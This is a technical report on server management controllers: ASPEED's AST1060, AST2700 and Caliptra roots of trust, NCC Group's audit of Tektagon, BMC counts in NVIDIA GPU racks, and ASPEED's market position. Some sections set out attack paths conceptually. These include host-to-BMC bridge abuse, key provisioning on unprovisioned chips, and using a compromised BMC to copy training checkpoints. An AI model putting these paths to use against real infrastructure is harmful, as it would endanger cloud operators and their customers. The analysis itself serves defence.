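The BMC and its flash communicate over SPI, a serial bus. NCC Group's *LeaPFRogging PFR Implementations* (2023) explains that a resilience chip sits on this bus, so every read and write must pass through the chip. Microsoft, Google, Intel and Lattice have similar products.

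ASPEED was promoting the AST1060 by 2020, and ASPEED's *Root of Trust Security IC (PFR IC)* gives March 2022 as its launch date. The chip keeps its own firmware in internal flash, so an intruder can't replace that firmware by rewriting the BMC's flash chip. ASPEED's *Platform Firmware Resilience SoC* describes the AST1060 as compliant with SP 800-193, which is the company's own assessment.

The chip's checks depend on the firmware that the board maker loads into it. One public example of this firmware is Tektagon, which AMI wrote and contributed to the Open Compute Project (OCP), whose members share data centre designs. According to AMI's description in *OCP OSF Tektagon Community Edition*, Tektagon verifies the working and recovery copies of the BMC's firmware, then does the same for the host's start-up firmware, before it lets the BMC start.

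Tektagon also rejects firmware older than a set version, a check that IBM's AST2600 design does not require. A maker can also revoke a signing key, and the chip then rejects updates signed with it. This would help a company that had shipped servers with a test key.

None of these checks runs until someone provisions the chip with the maker's key, so a factory can leave the AST1060 inactive, just as it can leave secure boot off on an AST2600. AMI instructs users to install the key with a program that runs on the BMC, so an intruder who controlled an unprovisioned server's BMC could, in principle, install their own key first.

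### What it filters afterwards

Once the BMC is running, the AST1060 filters its flash commands in hardware. *fix(ast10x0-spim): correct control bits and mux polarity*, Liu's change to the open firmware project OpenPRoT, shows how software configures the filter. The software supplies a list of up to 32 permitted commands and fills in two tables, one for reading and one for writing, that allow or forbid access to each 16 KB block of flash. It then sets a one-way lock on the settings. The filter is much finer-grained than the write filters on the AST2500's P2A bridge, where one setting covers all of the BMC's main memory.

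Suppose a board maker pairs an AST1060 with an AST2500 whose P2A bridge is open. An intruder with root on the host uses the bridge to operate the BMC's flash controller and tries to erase part of the BMC's firmware. The erase command has to cross the SPI bus, where the AST1060's filter stops it if the tables mark that part of the flash as read-only. The intruder can still change the programs in the BMC's memory, as Eclypsium did on QCT's server, because those writes never cross the SPI bus. This would let the intruder take over the BMC, but only until its next restart.

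Some blocks must stay writable because the BMC has to save its accounts, settings and logs. An intruder could add an administrator account there, and the account would survive a restart even though every signature was valid. Regenscheid's draft acknowledges that some critical settings are hard to protect strongly because operating systems and drivers rely on being able to change them.

A permissive configuration weakens the filter further. The ready-made BMC policy in Liu's code allows reading and writing across the whole flash, and its command list includes the erase and write commands. With that policy, a compromised BMC could replace its own firmware, and the AST1060 would detect the change only at the next start. The policy may be a starting point for developers rather than one a maker would ship.

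Boards also lose a little speed. In November 2021, ASPEED changed its U-Boot to skip the step that tunes flash timing when an AST1060 is present, according to OpenBMC's change history, apparently because the chip limits the speed of the SPI bus.

### How it restores a good image

If the working copy of the firmware fails its check and the recovery copy passes, resilience firmware can write the good copy over the bad one before the BMC starts. A well-configured filter keeps the recovery copy read-only while the BMC runs, so an intruder can't corrupt both copies.

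OpenPRoT also handles a BMC that gets stuck while using the flash. In *fixed SPIM1/2 CSNIN stuck low(asserted) problem*, the AST1060 waits for a set time, then holds the BMC in reset, takes over the flash, resets it and tries again.

Regenscheid discusses the drawbacks of automatic recovery. The recovery copy may contain the same vulnerability that the intruder exploited, letting the intruder attack again after each repair. Overwriting the altered firmware may also destroy evidence of what happened. Some owners may therefore prefer the server to stop and wait for an administrator, although that is slow if an attack hits thousands of machines at once.

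### The Tektagon audit

In October 2022, AMI announced the open-source release of Tektagon, which it describes as firmware for "the AST1060 SOC". A researcher at the security company NCC Group found two kinds of memory error in the code in a single afternoon. The errors were in AMI's software, not ASPEED's silicon, so other firmware for the same chip would not necessarily share them.

The first error was in the code that handles commands sent by the BMC and the host's chipset over I2C, a slow two-wire bus. One command adds a byte to a 64-byte buffer. The code never checked whether the buffer was full, so a sender could write up to 192 bytes past its end. A matching read command had no limit either, so a sender could copy the AST1060's memory a byte at a time.

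The second error occurred when Tektagon read a public key from the external flash. The key begins with a number giving its length, and Tektagon copied that many bytes into a 512-byte buffer without checking the number. The same mistake appeared in five places. The buffer was on the stack, which also holds the program's return addresses, and AMI had not enabled the usual safeguard for detecting stack overwrites. NCC Group judged this error highly exploitable.

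A compromised BMC could try to exploit either error, by sending too many commands or by putting a malformed key in the flash if the filter let it write there. NCC Group considered a compromised BMC a more likely attacker than someone with physical access, and thought it could use the errors to defeat the firmware checks or to keep control of the server after a restart. On a board where other devices share the I2C bus, the host's operating system might also be able to send the commands. The researcher found the errors by reading the code and did not report an attack on a real board.

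NCC Group reported the errors to AMI on 25 October 2022. AMI released its main repair more than five months later, on 6 April 2023, but this fixed only the first error and part of the second. In July, AMI said that the remaining faulty functions were unused, and NCC Group confirmed this in August before publishing. AMI had therefore removed the practical risk from the public code. However, it assigned no CVE numbers, so an owner who checks firmware against the public vulnerability catalogue would not find these errors. AMI (2025) was still presenting Tektagon on the AST1060 in August 2025.

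The audit illustrates the draft's condition for helper devices. The AST1060 has to read data from a flash chip and accept messages from a BMC that an intruder may control, and either input is a way to attack the AST1060 itself.

### Caliptra in the AST2700

Caliptra is a block of circuits that a chip designer builds into a larger chip. CHIPS Alliance (2022), a Linux Foundation project for open hardware, names AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA as Caliptra's founders. OCP publishes the specification, and CHIPS Alliance hosts the circuit design and the firmware. CHIPS Alliance also announced speakers from Intel and Marvell for Caliptra-related sessions at an OCP conference in October 2026.

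The big cloud companies have the buying power to spread Caliptra. SemiAnalysis talked to engineers at the 2022 launch and wrote in *Caliptra* that it expected Microsoft and Google to require the design in every processor, network chip and storage controller that suppliers sold them for their data centres.

ASPEED (2026) announced in June that the AST2700 and three companion chips use Caliptra 2.x, without giving a more exact version. One of the companion chips, the AST1080, has the same role as the AST1060.

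Caliptra measures firmware, which means that it records a hash of each stage before that stage runs. An unofficial guide for developers, the *AST2700 Enablement Guide*, gives this sequence:

| Stage | What measures it |
|---|---|
| Caliptra's first replaceable code | Code fixed in Caliptra |
| Caliptra's main firmware | Caliptra's first replaceable code |
| SPL | Caliptra's main firmware |
| U-Boot | SPL, which sends the hash to Caliptra |
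| Linux kernel and hardware description | U-Boot |

Caliptra then signs certificates that tie these hashes to an identity stored permanently in the chip. Another computer can request the certificates and compare the hashes with those of the official firmware, a process called remote attestation. If the hashes differ, the owner can withhold passwords or work from that server.

This sequence closes a gap in IBM's design for the AST2600, where an altered SPL could record a false hash of itself. On the AST2700, Caliptra measures the SPL before it runs. An altered SPL could still record a false hash of U-Boot, but the SPL's own hash would reveal the alteration. The guide's sequence ends with the kernel, so these measurements would not reveal a change to the BMC's web server or other programs.

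According to the guide, Caliptra defaults to a pass-through mode in which the BMC starts without enforcement, and an owner who leaves it in that mode gives up remote attestation. The AST2700 also has secure boot, which a maker must enable for the chip to reject bad firmware.

The guide isn't fully reliable. For instance, it lists one main processor core for the AST2600, while QEMU's documentation lists two. The guide's boot sequence may also be simplified. QEMU's newer boot code for the AST2700 uses a Caliptra manifest, a list of images to load, which can include firmware for secondary processors that the guide's sequence omits.

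Caliptra also leaves much of SP 800-193 to other parts of the server. Lattice's *Universal Platform Firmware Resiliency (PFR)* assigns secure boot and attestation to Caliptra and says separate devices can handle updates, protection and recovery. Lattice sells such devices, so it has a commercial interest in dividing the work this way, but ASPEED's product range follows the same split, with the AST1080 offered alongside the AST2700.

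### Open designs and closed ones

ASPEED first used a chain of trust on the AST2600 that its engineers called "proprietary". According to OpenBMC's change history, they later replaced it with U-Boot's standard image check and removed the old code. Outsiders can read the code for that check, but nothing comparable seems to be public for the fixed code and circuits that verify the SPL in the AST2600.

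Caliptra extends public inspection to the first link in the chain. In *Delivering consistency and transparency for cloud hardware security*, Microsoft promised the circuit design in a form that chip makers could build into their products. Someone reading such a design might notice a fault like the AST2500's half-working off switch for iLPC2AHB before the chip is made.

However, the published design covers only the Caliptra block. ASPEED designs the connections around it, including the buses and any bridges, and a buyer has no easy way to confirm that the finished chip matches the published circuits. Publication also helps only if someone reads the code. Someone read Tektagon's code in the month of the announcement, which supports the case for openness, but the repair took far longer than the discovery.

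Caliptra's firmware is written in Rust, a programming language that normally stops a program when it tries to write past the end of a buffer. Rust would probably have prevented the damage from both Tektagon errors, but it does not catch a wrong setting. OpenPRoT's code for the AST1060 is also in Rust, and Liu had to correct a driver that reversed the two positions of a flash switch, so that selecting the AST1060 connected the BMC. The same driver contained a "guessed" format for the filter's tables.

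### OpenPRoT

OpenPRoT is a project to write open firmware for chips like the AST1060. CHIPS Alliance reported its launch at OCP's 2025 Global Summit. ABI Research, a market research company, describes the project as led by AMD and says the firmware would run on top of Caliptra in servers and accelerators. OpenPRoT says it exists because of supplier lock-in, since resilience firmware usually fits one platform and changing suppliers therefore requires a long and costly conversion.

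The AST1060 is the OpenPRoT project's main chip so far, according to another unofficial guide, *Hardware Targets*. In August 2026, ASPEED (2026) announced that it would show a security architecture based on OpenPRoT at an OCP conference. Common firmware could make it easier to replace ASPEED's protection chip with a rival's, but for now a customer who adopts OpenPRoT is likely to start with an ASPEED part. A customer whose BMC is also from ASPEED would then rely on one company for both the BMC and the chip that protects it.

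OpenPRoT is unfinished. Its *Firmware Resiliency* chapter restates NIST's three principles, but the sections on how the protection chip and the devices connected to it should meet them contain only "TBD". Developers have also been working on basic functions. One change, *Complete the AST1060 SPI-monitor handoff from the RoT*, finishes the step in which the AST1060 gives the BMC and the host access to their flash.

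### What outsiders know about the AST2700

ASPEED planned to begin volume production of the AST2700 in 2025, but did not say in its June 2026 announcement whether it had. The chip does exist. ASPEED (2026) announced in April that it would demonstrate the AST2700 in Barcelona, and QEMU's code lists two revisions of the silicon, A1 and A2. Software support was still incomplete in February, when the *AST2700 Enablement Guide* listed the Linux driver for communicating with Caliptra as under review.

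ASPEED says that its Caliptra-based chips resist physical tampering and form an "unbreachable" barrier. No independent test of either claim appears to have been published. The AST1060 has had somewhat more outside attention, but NCC Group examined AMI's firmware, not the chip's filters. Researchers can't test those filters in QEMU either, because the emulator lacks them, according to *docs/system/arm/aspeed*, a patch from an ASPEED engineer (Lin, 2025).

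The public documentation also does not show whether the AST2700 has the host-to-BMC bridges or how they are set by default. The *AST2700 Enablement Guide* covers the chip's new connections in some detail but never mentions the bridges. Layet's kernel patches show that the host can still share memory with the AST2700 over PCIe, but a shared buffer does not by itself give the host access to the whole address space. ASPEED may have kept the AST2600's closed defaults or removed the bridges. Someone would have to run a test like culvert's on a real AST2700 to find out.

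Like secure boot, Caliptra could not protect against an open bridge. If the host changed a program in the BMC's memory after start-up, the certificates would still describe the official firmware. A computer checking them would accept a BMC running the intruder's code as genuine.

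## ASPEED controllers in GPU racks

An ordinary server has one main board and one host, so one BMC is usually enough. An AI rack holds dozens of boards, and many of them need their own controller. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 rack has 72 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models. It contains up to 81 BMCs, according to Quartr's *ASPEED Technology (5274) Investor presentation summary* (2026), an automated digest of ASPEED's investor material.

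### Why one rack needs so many

The *DGX GB200 User Guide* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes a rack with 18 compute trays. Each is a separate computer with two CPUs, four GPUs and its own operating system. Nine more trays hold the switches for NVLink, the fast connection between the GPUs. Power shelves supply the rack with direct current. Each compute tray and switch tray has a BMC so that an administrator can restart or repair it while the others keep running.

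The BMC in a compute tray shares its work with a host management controller (HMC). According to NVIDIA's release notes, the HMC's signed firmware bundle also contains GPU firmware, which suggests that the HMC manages the GPU boards.

NVIDIA's design also puts two BlueField-3 network cards in each tray. Each card is a small computer with its own operating system and its own BMC. According to NVIDIA's BlueField documentation, this BMC can manage the card when the card's operating system has failed, and a separate power input lets it force a restart. NVIDIA also recommends the BMC for "untrusted platforms", where the operator can't rely on the host. A cloud company, for example, can run its network controls on the card, out of reach of a customer who has root on the host.

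The switch tray has a processor that runs NVIDIA's switch operating system, and its BMC keeps hardware management separate from that software. Some cloud companies require this separation, according to NVIDIA's switch manual. NVIDIA's *Automated Rack Import Process* describes a set-up tool that also assigns a network address to each power shelf, so each shelf must contain some kind of controller. ServeTheHome, a server review website, notes that BMCs have spread from servers to network switches, cooling units and power shelves.

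### Checking the count

ASPEED has given several totals for these racks. The figure of 81 probably dates from 2024, because the company history in the same presentation ends in 2023. Quartr's digest of the second-quarter 2024 presentation gives 87, and ASPEED repeated that number to the Taipei Times (2024) in November. In May 2025, the company told the Taipei Times (2025) that a rack with NVIDIA's newer GB300 chips typically had 71, and that GB200 racks had a similar number.

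None of these sources breaks the totals down, but a breakdown based on the manufacturers' documents fits all three. In a GB200 rack, 18 compute trays with four controllers each and nine switch trays with one each make 81. Six power shelves add six more, for a total of 87. NVIDIA's rack has eight power shelves, Lenovo's *Rack front view* allows six or eight, and GIGABYTE's layout shows six.

According to *Appendix B* of an NVIDIA cluster design guide, a GB300 tray has only one BlueField-3 card. If each tray also has a BMC and an HMC, 18 trays contain 54 controllers. One controller in each of the nine switch trays and eight power shelves listed in NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components* would bring the total to 71.

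| Controller | GB200 NVL72 | GB300 NVL72 | Chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute tray BMC | 18 | 18 | AST2600 in the GB200 |
| HMC | 18 | 18 (assumed) | Not confirmed |
| BlueField card BMC | 36 | 18 | AST2600 |
| Switch tray BMC | 9 | 9 | Not confirmed |
| Total without power shelves | 81 | 63 | |
| Power shelf controller | 6 or 8 | 6 or 8 | Not confirmed |
| Total | 87 or 89 | 69 or 71 | |

As another check, ASPEED's 2024 presentation gives 49 controllers for the half-size GB200 rack, which has 36 GPUs. Two of these racks therefore have 98 controllers, 11 more than one NVL72. SemiAnalysis says the pair needs twice as many NVLink switch chips. That would add nine switch trays, and two extra power shelves would account for the other two controllers. The breakdown is likely but unproven, because other combinations could produce the same totals.

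Many racks probably contain fewer controllers than these. In 2024 SemiAnalysis expected most buyers to leave out the BlueField-3 cards because they wouldn't need the extra network capacity. A GB200 rack without these cards has 45 controllers, plus those in its power shelves. Amazon, Google and Microsoft planned to use network cards of their own design, which may have management controllers too.

ASPEED said in 2024 that a rack of H100s, an earlier NVIDIA GPU, had 12 BMCs, and in 2025 it gave the number as 15. Part of the increase from those racks to the NVL72 comes from fitting more GPUs into each rack, since it takes nine H100 servers, with eight GPUs each, to match one NVL72.

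### Which positions use ASPEED chips

Public documents confirm the AST2600 in two of the positions. *Add device tree for Nvidia's GB200NVL BMC* (Thai, 2025), a Linux patch, describes the compute tray's controller as AST2600-based, and HPE lists the same chip for its GB200 system. NVIDIA's documentation names the AST2600 as the BMC on BlueField cards. Each compute tray holds two of these cards, so the two positions account for 54 of the 81 controllers in a GB200 rack.

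NVIDIA's switch manual does not name the chip in the switch tray. The HMCs and power shelves may also use ASPEED parts, which would explain why ASPEED includes them in its totals. But ASPEED could equally have been counting every controller in the rack as a possible sale.

NVIDIA's next generation of racks, Vera Rubin, also uses the AST2600. The July patch *Add device tree for NVIDIA VR-NVL BMC* (Huang, 2026) describes an AST2600-based controller for the racks' compute trays. Supermicro (2026) announced in September that it had begun shipping Vera Rubin NVL72 racks. QCT lists a 1U server (about 4.4 cm high) with NVIDIA's Vera processors that has four AST2600s because it holds four separate hosts.

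The AST2600, introduced in 2019, is therefore going into AI hardware in late 2026. The AST2700 arrived too late to replace it easily, since ASPEED said in May 2025 that volume production would start in the first quarter of 2026. Security assessments of current NVIDIA racks should start with the AST2600 and its firmware, and should not assume that the racks have the AST2700's Caliptra root of trust.

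### A cluster of 100,800 GPUs

A cluster of 1,400 GB200 racks built to NVIDIA's full design has 100,800 GPUs and 113,400 controllers, not counting those in the power shelves. At least 75,600 of the controllers are AST2600s, with 25,200 in the compute trays and 50,400 on the BlueField cards. Without the cards, the cluster has 63,000 controllers, of which 25,200 are confirmed AST2600s. The same number of GPUs would fill 12,600 H100 servers, each with its own host BMC and any controllers on its network cards.

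Smaller installations have similar proportions. NVIDIA's *Appendix B* lists 576 GPUs, 144 compute trays and 144 BlueField-3 cards for eight GB300 racks. If each rack has eight power shelves, the racks contain 568 controllers by the breakdown above.

If a factory failed to set up secure boot on one AST2600 in a thousand, about 76 of the 75,600 would start without it. An operator can't find them all by inspecting a sample of trays, so software has to query every controller and compare the results with a list of what the operator bought.

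Updates are harder to organise because the controllers don't all run the same firmware. The compute tray and the BlueField card both use the AST2600 but have separate firmware images. If a new flaw needed a change to one of the chip's settings, NVIDIA or the server maker would have to make the change in each image, test it and distribute it. The operator would then have to install each new image on thousands of controllers.

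BlueField BMCs keep two copies of their firmware, so a failed update might not disable the card. If neither copy starts, the host's BMC can restore one over a local connection. NVIDIA warns that an update may require a power cycle, which would interrupt any job running on that tray. One job may use all 72 GPUs in the rack, so an operator would probably wait for it to finish or save its progress before updating the rack.

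### How the controllers are connected

Switches at the top of the rack connect the BMCs of the compute trays, BlueField cards and switch trays to a management network that NVIDIA calls ipminet. The head node, the server that runs the management software, uses this network to reach every tray, the power shelves and the top-of-rack switches. Storage traffic and traffic between GPUs in different racks do not use this network. SemiAnalysis notes that operators also use the management network to reinstall operating systems.

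The controllers also have local connections. The host's BMC can monitor a BlueField card by communicating with the card's BMC over SMBus, a slow two-wire bus. The host can repair the card over PCIe when the operator trusts the host. In NVIDIA's "zero-trust" mode, the operator has to use the card's management port instead.

In the switch tray, the processor reaches the BMC through a USB connection that behaves like a private Ethernet network. Each can run without the other, so the BMC can restart without stopping the switches. The manual requires the processor's management software to use only this link, so that its messages can't leak onto the wider management network. A separate root-of-trust chip checks new firmware before the tray installs it.

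ASPEED wants to replace many of the local buses with a single USB connection. In April 2026 it demonstrated this approach, called the Open Boot and Management Framework Interface Consolidation Protocol (OBMF-ICP). An AST2700 acted as the main BMC, and a smaller controller, the AST1030, connected it to peripheral modules and GPU-type accelerators. One USB link carried the messages that would otherwise need several older interfaces. ASPEED Technology (2026) announced another demonstration for August.

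The OBMF protocol is still in development. The Open Compute Project lists version 0.7.1 of the specification, dated 30 October 2025. New security protocols are outside its scope, so the link's security will depend on existing protocols and on the firmware at each end. DMTF, a standards body for server management, has drafted the *OBMF over MCTP Binding Specification*, which describes how to carry OBMF messages over an existing management protocol.

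ASPEED is also adding layers of controllers. Quartr's *ASPEED Technology*, a digest of ASPEED's presentation for the third quarter of 2026, describes a rack controller that coordinates the whole rack, BMCs that manage servers, and satellite controllers that each manage one node or module. Semicon Leaders Asia's *ASPEED and Lattice Partner to Deliver Flexible Server Management* reports that one satellite controller, the AST1840, supports OBMF-ICP and includes circuits that customers can reprogram. If rack designers adopt this arrangement, an intruder who controls a BMC could reach many modules through one protocol. A BMC already has much of this access through older buses, so the new arrangement would mainly make access more convenient for both operators and intruders.

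### What a new bridge flaw would mean

No public report describes a bridge flaw in NVIDIA's racks. The flaws in the AST2400 and AST2500 are not evidence of one, because ASPEED closed the known routes in later AST2600s. The consequences of a new flaw are still worth working out, because so many controllers share the design.

A newly discovered route from the host into the AST2600's memory would cross the boundary between a compute tray's operating system and its BMC. An attacker would need root on that tray, which a bare-metal customer has from the start. Whether the route worked would also depend on which of the chip's buses the board's designers had connected to the host.

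The BMC on a BlueField card manages the card's own processor, so an attacker would probably need control of the card's operating system before trying the same route. A customer with root on the host doesn't normally have that control when the operator runs the card in zero-trust mode. The same silicon flaw could therefore expose the compute tray's BMC to a customer but not the BMCs on the cards.

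NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the company's security researchers used a compromised BMC to change a host's boot settings and open a root session without a password. They could also write to the host's firmware flash and disable secure boot.

On a rented tray, the next customer would be the likely victim. According to NVIDIA's user guide, a tray's local drives can hold temporary checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. An intruder who controls the BMC could restart the tray from another boot image and copy a checkpoint from an unencrypted drive.

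Each attack would have to start from a host, so the flaw would not spread over the network by itself. But a customer who rented hundreds of trays could attack all their BMCs at once, and the same program would probably work on each. To reach other customers' trays, the attacker would need a password or a flaw in the BMCs' network services. NVIDIA's researchers found such flaws in AMI's firmware, including one that let them run code on a BMC before logging in. They reported 18 vulnerabilities and wrote working attacks for nine. AMI could fix all 18 in firmware, without a new chip.

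### Limiting the damage

If the chip had a working setting to disable the new route, BMC firmware could use it to close the route. If the setting failed, as it partly does for the AST2500's Super I/O bridge, the operator might have to disable a whole bus or stop giving customers root on the host. Replacing 25,200 soldered chips would take far longer than either.

Even with secure boot and separate root-of-trust chips, an operator would have to restart every BMC between customers, reinstall its firmware and reset its accounts and settings. In a full GB200 rack, that includes four controllers in each compute tray. Checking only the host's BMC could miss a compromise of the others.

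NVIDIA's researchers advise operators to isolate BMCs from other traffic and never expose them to the internet. But ipminet, the management network, connects all the controllers in a rack, so isolating it as a whole would not stop one compromised BMC from contacting another. To prevent that, an operator can set the switches so that each BMC can communicate only with the head node. The head node then becomes the most valuable target, since it can send commands to every tray.

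GPU cloud companies have begun to test BMCs themselves. Supermicro disclosed a flaw in its BMC e-mail settings in June 2026 and credits CoreWeave's security team with finding it. An attacker needs administrator rights to exploit the flaw, and a customer could get them through a bridge that gave write access to the BMC's memory.

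## ASPEED's share of the market and its rivals

Chris Lin, ASPEED's chairman, worked in the graphics business before founding the company in November 2004. According to ASPEED, he built a multimedia product team at Silicon Integrated Systems in 1993. Ten years later he led the spin-off of XGI Technology and ran its graphics chip development. His background suited BMCs, which include the server's graphics device.

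Lin credits Quanta, now one of ASPEED's biggest customers, with the inspiration. In 2024, the Taipei Times reported him as saying that Quanta made the world's first BMC in 2004. BMCs are older than that. The IPMI standard described them in 1998, so he may have meant a particular design. He also said ASPEED's small single-chip BMC gradually replaced bulky, expensive predecessors.

ASPEED's list of milestones suggests that software partnerships also helped it grow. It introduced its first BMC in 2005 and made its first mass-production shipment in 2006. By then it had partnerships with ATEN, AMI and Avocent (now Vertiv), so a server maker could buy the chip and license firmware for it instead of writing its own. Intel's investment arm invested in ASPEED in 2011.

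### The purchase of Pilot

ASPEED says its 2016 purchase of Pilot, a rival product line, made it the largest supplier of BMC chips. Pilot originated at ServerEngines, a Californian company founded in 2004, the same year as ASPEED. GlobalSpec's *Broadcom Inc. Integrated Baseboard Management Controller, Pilot 3* describes a chip that combined the BMC, Super I/O, graphics and remote console, much as ASPEED's chips do.

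ASPEED was Pilot's fourth owner in about six years. Emulex, which made network and storage adapters, completed its purchase of ServerEngines, Pilot's first owner, in August 2010, according to Network Computing's *ServerEngines Acquired By Emulex* (2010). The chip company Avago later bought Emulex. Avago then bought Broadcom and took its name, according to StorageReview's *Avago completes acquisition of Broadcom* (2016). Emulex and Broadcom had much larger businesses than BMCs, but ASPEED depended on BMCs. In 2025, Lin still expected them to bring in 80 percent of the company's revenue, the Taipei Times reported.

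ASPEED's history gives the year of the purchase but not the price. StorageNewsletter's *Avago Acquiring Emulex for $606 Million* lists Emulex's purchase of ServerEngines at $159 million. That figure is a poor guide to Pilot's value in 2016 because the earlier deal also included a family of fast network chips.

ASPEED is still a small company. It had 120 employees in October 2026 and revenue of NT$13.8 billion (about US$460 million at the mid-2025 exchange rate) in the first ten months of that year, according to Quartr's digest of its latest investor presentation. Revenue for all of 2025 was NT$9.1 billion, according to Quartr's *ASPEED Technology (5274) Q4 2025 earnings summary*.

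### How reliable the 70 percent figure is

The Taipei Times reported the 70 percent figure in November 2024. It named no source and did not specify whether the figure was a share of chips sold or of revenue.

The only figure for 2026 is weaker because it is a second-hand forecast whose method readers can't check. *個股報告解析-Aspeed 信驊科技*, an investor's blog post, cites an unnamed report that put ASPEED's share at about 70 percent and forecast 84 percent for 2026. The trade publication DIGITIMES wrote in March 2026 that ASPEED dominated the BMC sector, and ASPEED claims first place in its own presentation, but neither source supports a particular percentage. The best available estimate is therefore still 70 percent, though the true share may have risen since.

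ASPEED's share of BMC revenue could differ considerably from its share of units sold. If it sold 70 of every 100 BMCs and charged 50 percent more than its rivals, it would collect $105 for every $30 they collected. Its share would then be 70 percent by units and 78 percent by revenue.

ASPEED's share also depends on which chips the analyst counts. HPE uses its own BMC design in most of its servers, so a count of chips sold on the open market would leave those out. If in-house chips made up a tenth of all BMCs, a 70 percent share of the open market would be 63 percent of the total.

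### The concentration index

Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of suppliers' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, while ten equal suppliers score 10 × 10², or 1,000. Under US merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

ASPEED's 70 percent share alone adds 70², or 4,900 points, to the index. If one company held the other 30 percent, it would add 900 points, for a total of 5,800. If hundreds of tiny companies shared that 30 percent, they would add almost nothing. The table shows the same calculation for the other two possible values of ASPEED's share.

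| ASPEED's share | Basis | ASPEED's points | Index if one rival has the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | In-house chips are a tenth of all BMCs (assumed) | 3,969 | 5,338 |
| 70% | Reported in November 2024 | 4,900 | 5,800 |
| 84% | Forecast for 2026 | 7,056 | 7,312 |

The uncertainty about ASPEED's share doesn't affect the classification, because the share would have to drop below about 42 percent before the index could fall to 1,800. However, the threshold is meant for judging mergers, and having a large share does not by itself break US law.

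The server market is much less concentrated than the market for BMC chips. *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion in the Second Quarter* (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026), from the market research company IDC, gives Dell 13.4 percent of server revenue, Supermicro 6.1, Lenovo 5.1, HPE 3.5 and IEIT Systems 2.4. Together these five add only about 261 points to the server market's Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Another 53.9 percent goes to what IDC calls "ODM Direct", manufacturers that sell straight to customers such as large cloud companies. IDC does not split this group by company, so the full index is unknown. A buyer who switches server brands can still receive an ASPEED BMC.

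### Nuvoton

Nuvoton, also Taiwanese, is the main alternative that any server maker can buy. QEMU's *Nuvoton iBMC boards* describes its NPCM7xx family as BMCs with one or two ARM Cortex-A9 cores, with some versions for ordinary business servers and others for large data centres. The boards QEMU can emulate include two from Quanta, a leading ASPEED customer, so Quanta has built servers with Nuvoton's chips too.

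According to RadioRadar's *Nuvoton Secure Silicon for AI Cloud & OCP Platforms*, Nuvoton's current Arbel NPCM8mnx puts a complete BMC subsystem in one package and cuts the board space a BMC needs by up to 70 percent. It also has built-in cryptography designed to resist quantum computers. The space savings give designers of dense AI racks a reason besides price to consider Nuvoton.

Microsoft is Nuvoton's best-known partner. Huang and Wang reported in *Nuvoton readies Microsoft co-developed BMC chip for mass production in 2025* that the two companies had developed a BMC together. A cloud company of Microsoft's size can justify the engineering because it can use the chip in a very large number of servers. Dell, the largest server brand, sells its management controller under the name iDRAC. It probably also buys recent versions of the chip from Nuvoton, though it does not advertise the supplier.

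### In-house chips, Chinese chips and servers without a BMC

HPE's controller, iLO, uses HPE's own chip, so most of HPE's servers don't depend on ASPEED. HPE doesn't offer the chip to competitors as a replacement for ASPEED's. It still relies on ASPEED in systems designed by another company, such as its version of NVIDIA's GB200 system, which has an AST2600.

Chinese companies have reasons to avoid foreign parts, including US export restrictions and their government's preference for domestic technology. Huawei's chip division, HiSilicon, and the processor maker Loongson have both designed BMCs, but it is unclear how many Chinese servers use them. China accounts for 16 percent of worldwide server revenue, according to IDC. If it buys the same proportion of BMCs and ASPEED now supplies 70 percent of them, a complete move to domestic chips would cut ASPEED's worldwide share to about 59 percent.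 The company would still contribute about 3,500 points to the index.

Oxide Computer, a US company that sells complete server racks, replaces the conventional BMC in each server with a much simpler microcontroller that runs Oxide's own small operating system. The microcontroller switches the server on and off and monitors it, but has no graphics device and provides no remote screen. Oxide can do this because it designs the servers, firmware and management software together. A company that buys servers from several makers and manages them all with standard tools can't easily do the same.

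### Why switching is slow

A server maker that wants to replace an ASPEED chip with one from Nuvoton must first redesign the circuit board, because the chips have different pins and need different wiring to their memory, flash, fans, sensors and host. Engineers usually switch chips when they are already designing a new generation of boards. Supermicro, for example, introduced ASPEED chips with its X10 boards, after using none in the X9 generation.

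The Open Compute Project's DC-SCM design puts the BMC on a removable card with a standard connector, so a server maker can design a new card without changing the main board. This removes much of the hardware work, but the card still needs its own firmware.

OpenBMC supports both companies' chips, so a server maker that switches between them does not have to rewrite all of its software. But the boot program and many low-level drivers depend on the chip. Each board also needs its own wiring description, and Johannes Truschnigg's Gigabyte board lacked one.

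The host's start-up firmware and graphics driver may need changes too. Changing one ASPEED setting stopped some older versions of Linux from installing on Gigabyte's servers, and switching to a different chip creates more ways for such failures to happen.

Switching chips also means redoing the security setup. The new chip stores keys in its own way, has its own secure boot settings and may have its own routes from the host to the BMC's memory. The factory needs new tools and procedures, and customers who check firmware by remote attestation need new reference hashes.

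Finally, the maker has to test the finished server and get approval from operating system suppliers and large customers. Some customers also require security certificates that apply to a particular version of the hardware and firmware. Changing the BMC can mean repeating all this for every server model.

The possible saving is small by comparison. Lin told reporters in 2024 that NVIDIA regards ASPEED's BMC as essential but "inexpensive". According to IDC, the average server with GPUs sold for almost $170,200 in the second quarter of 2026, and the average server without an accelerator for nearly $13,000. Saving a few dollars on the BMC would make little difference to either price, but a maker that launches late could lose a whole contract.

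ASPEED's prices suggest that customers don't leave easily. Lin told an industry forum in September 2026 that the company had doubled its BMC's price by adding functions, according to 三立新聞網's *股王董座林鴻明論壇開示 IC設計升級關鍵* (2026). Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the chips, rose from 64 percent in 2024 to 68 percent in 2025 and 69.5 percent in the third quarter of 2026. This is only indirect evidence of market power, because newer chips do more and strong demand for AI servers would help any supplier's margins.

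### Dependence on factories and packaging

ASPEED designs its chips and relies on other companies to make them. TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, makes the AST2700 on a 12-nanometre process. Other companies then cut the finished silicon wafers into chips, put each chip in a protective package with electrical contacts, and test it.

A shortage at any step can therefore hold up a server that costs thousands of times as much as its BMC. In the worldwide chip shortage of 2021 and 2022, manufacturers of cars and electronics had nearly finished products waiting for cheap parts. Similarly, a server may have all its processors and memory, but without a BMC its owner can't manage it remotely, and on many boards the host won't switch on.

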